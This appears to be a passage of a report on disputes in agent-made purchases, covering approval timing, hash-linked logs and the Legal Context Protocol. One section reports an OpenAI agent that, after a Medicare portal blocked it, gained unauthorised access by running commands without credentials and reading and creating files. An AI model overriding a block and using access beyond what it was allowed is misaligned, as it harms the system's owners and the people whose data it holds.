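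The choice of safeguard also depends on the deal's value. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, advisory guidance from a draft standard for agents' transactions, describes holding funds until delivery as appropriate for high-value commitments. For large numbers of small purchases, where a formal dispute would cost more than it was worth, it suggests using software to compare what the seller promised with what it delivered.

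### If the supplier refuses after the finance lead approves

Suppose the finance lead approves the $21,300 order at 10:00, and the approval is valid until 10:15. At 10:08 the supplier's manager refuses because the other customer needs its parts today.

If the supplier hasn't yet accepted the order, the manufacturer only needs to release the money it had set aside. The approval is still unused, because single-use evidence counts as used only when the supplier accepts the order.

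That leaves seven minutes in which the supplier could still accept the order. If the agent immediately buys from another company and the manager changes their mind at 10:12, the manufacturer could end up with 800 parts. The agent should therefore withdraw the first order and get confirmation of the withdrawal before it places another.

The finance lead's approval doesn't cover an order from another supplier. Rival B's quote of $51 a part comes to $20,400, so it needs a new approval. Rival A's quote of $44 comes to $17,600, which the agent can spend without asking. But A would deliver three days later than B. Choosing A would save $2,800 on parts but cost the manufacturer $150,000 in lost production, at $50,000 a day. The agent should ask the production director which quote to accept, even though A's is within its spending limit.

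The supplier can help by giving a useful reason when it refuses. For example, without naming the other customer, it could say "We can't release 400 parts, but we can send 150 today", so the manufacturer knows what to do next. If the supplier only says no, the agent may keep sending slightly different orders.

If the supplier's computer accepted the order before the manager saw it, the supplier may already have a contract. The manager's refusal could then be a breach, and the manufacturer might claim compensation for the extra cost of buying elsewhere.

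### Joining two companies' records

If the manufacturer complains about the refusal, somebody has to work out what happened from two sets of records. Reece recommends that each company keep its part of the record in a form that nobody can secretly alter, and that others be able to combine the parts into a complete account. Most of Reece's other requirements are mandatory, but this one is not, and the draft doesn't specify how to meet it.

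One simple method starts with a common identifier. If both companies label every entry with request number 4471, an investigator can put the entries together:

| Time | Whose log | Entry for request 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Manufacturer | The finance lead approved $21,300 |
| 10:03 | Supplier | The approval is valid |
| 10:08 | Supplier | The manager refused the order, and the approval remains unused |
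| 10:09 | Manufacturer | The agent received the refusal and released the money |

Because the supplier logs the validity check and its decision separately, the manufacturer can see that the finance lead's signature wasn't the problem.

The times alone may mislead if the companies' clocks disagree. The supplier can show that the finance lead's approval came first by including the approval's hash in its own 10:03 entry.

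To make changes detectable, each company can also link its entries with hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Altering the 10:03 entry would change every later hash. The supplier could still rewrite the whole log and recalculate all the hashes, so it should regularly send the manufacturer its latest signed hash. If the supplier later rewrote those entries, its hashes would no longer match the manufacturer's copy. Even in a dispute, the companies don't have to exchange their full logs and can reveal just the entries for request 4471.

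Disputes can arise years later. Reece warns that signatures may have to remain unforgeable for as long as a company must keep its records, possibly even against future quantum computers.

### What a signed log can prove

A signed log can show that someone with the supplier's key recorded a refusal, and that nobody has changed the entry since the supplier shared the hash. But the supplier could have recorded a prior reservation as the reason when it actually refused because another buyer offered more money.

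A log can also be incomplete. If the agent used the director's login to place a second order, that order might not appear under request 4471. Joining the two companies' records exposes an omission when one company has an entry that the other lacks, but it can't expose an event missing from both.

Even a complete log may not settle whether the supplier kept its promise. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on disputes between agents, distinguishes a valid cryptographic proof from a fulfilled contract. If the supplier delivers 400 cracked parts, the signatures could all still be valid, so someone would have to inspect the parts.

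### Late notice of an agent's access to a Medicare portal

Sometimes the affected organisation doesn't know there is anything to investigate. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

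Nobody had asked Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, to approve the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well human approvers work, but it is useful for what happened afterwards, when one organisation had to tell another what its agent had done.

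OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government of the access. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, and the tabled documents show that its security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI was reviewing billions of past agent runs at the time. It told the government about a month later, on 10 September.

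OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia's staff didn't see it until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government's systems had also failed to detect the access, and Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

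The first public account was incomplete too. In September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". The documents tabled in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal controls. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report in Computertrends, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a law requiring companies to report breaches by their agents. At the time, companies could choose whether to disclose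 such breaches.

The government has since promised such a law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news report, says the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a deadline for reporting, though its length was still unclear. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, which would reduce their incentive to stay quiet.

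A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have addressed only the last month of OpenAI's delay. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, so companies also need to check their agents' records sooner. The manufacturer and supplier can set deadlines in their contract for checking records and reporting incidents, and name a contact at each company who will see an urgent message at any hour. An incident notice should include the time, the agent's identity and the affected request numbers, so the other company can find the matching entries in its own log.

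### The Legal Context Protocol

Two companies in a dispute may not agree on which terms applied. A seller can change the terms on its website after an agent buys something, and perhaps neither company kept the earlier version. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes an open standard, launched in June 2026, for recording those terms. The association runs the project with the technology company Integra Ledger, and Google and IBM are among the founding contributors.

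With the full process, the supplier publishes a small file at a standard address on its website. The file points to the supplier's terms and gives their hash:

1. The purchasing agent downloads the terms before it orders.
2. It computes their hash and compares it with the one quoted for the transaction.
3. If they match and the terms are acceptable, the agent proceeds, and the hash goes into the payment record.
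4. Both companies keep a copy of the terms.

In a dispute, either company can hash its copy of the terms file and compare the result with the hash in the payment record. Under the Legal Context Protocol, if the supplier changed its terms an hour after the order, the earlier version still governs that order. The file can also name the governing law and a method for resolving disputes, such as arbitration in New York.

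Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only a link to a downloadable copy of the terms. The hash and the dispute process are optional, so a supplier could follow the standard without giving its customers any way to prove what the terms said last month. The specification was still a preview draft, and its pages use two different names for the field that contains the hash.

The American Arbitration Association says that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable, and that it doesn't block transactions. The protocol therefore wouldn't stop an agent from accepting bad terms or exceeding its spending limit. It also refers to a dispute process without defining one. The *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) tried to standardise the dispute process in a machine-readable form, but the draft was due to expire in April 2026.

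Suppose the supplier delivers the parts a day late and the manufacturer wants its $2,900 rush fee back. The supplier's website now says rush fees are non-refundable, but the manufacturer believes the terms were different when its agent placed the order. A recorded hash of the terms would let them settle that quickly. They would still need the approval evidence to show what the finance lead agreed to, and the delivery records to show when the parts arrived. The customer whose reservation the supplier broke never accepted those terms, so its claim would depend on its own contract with the supplier.
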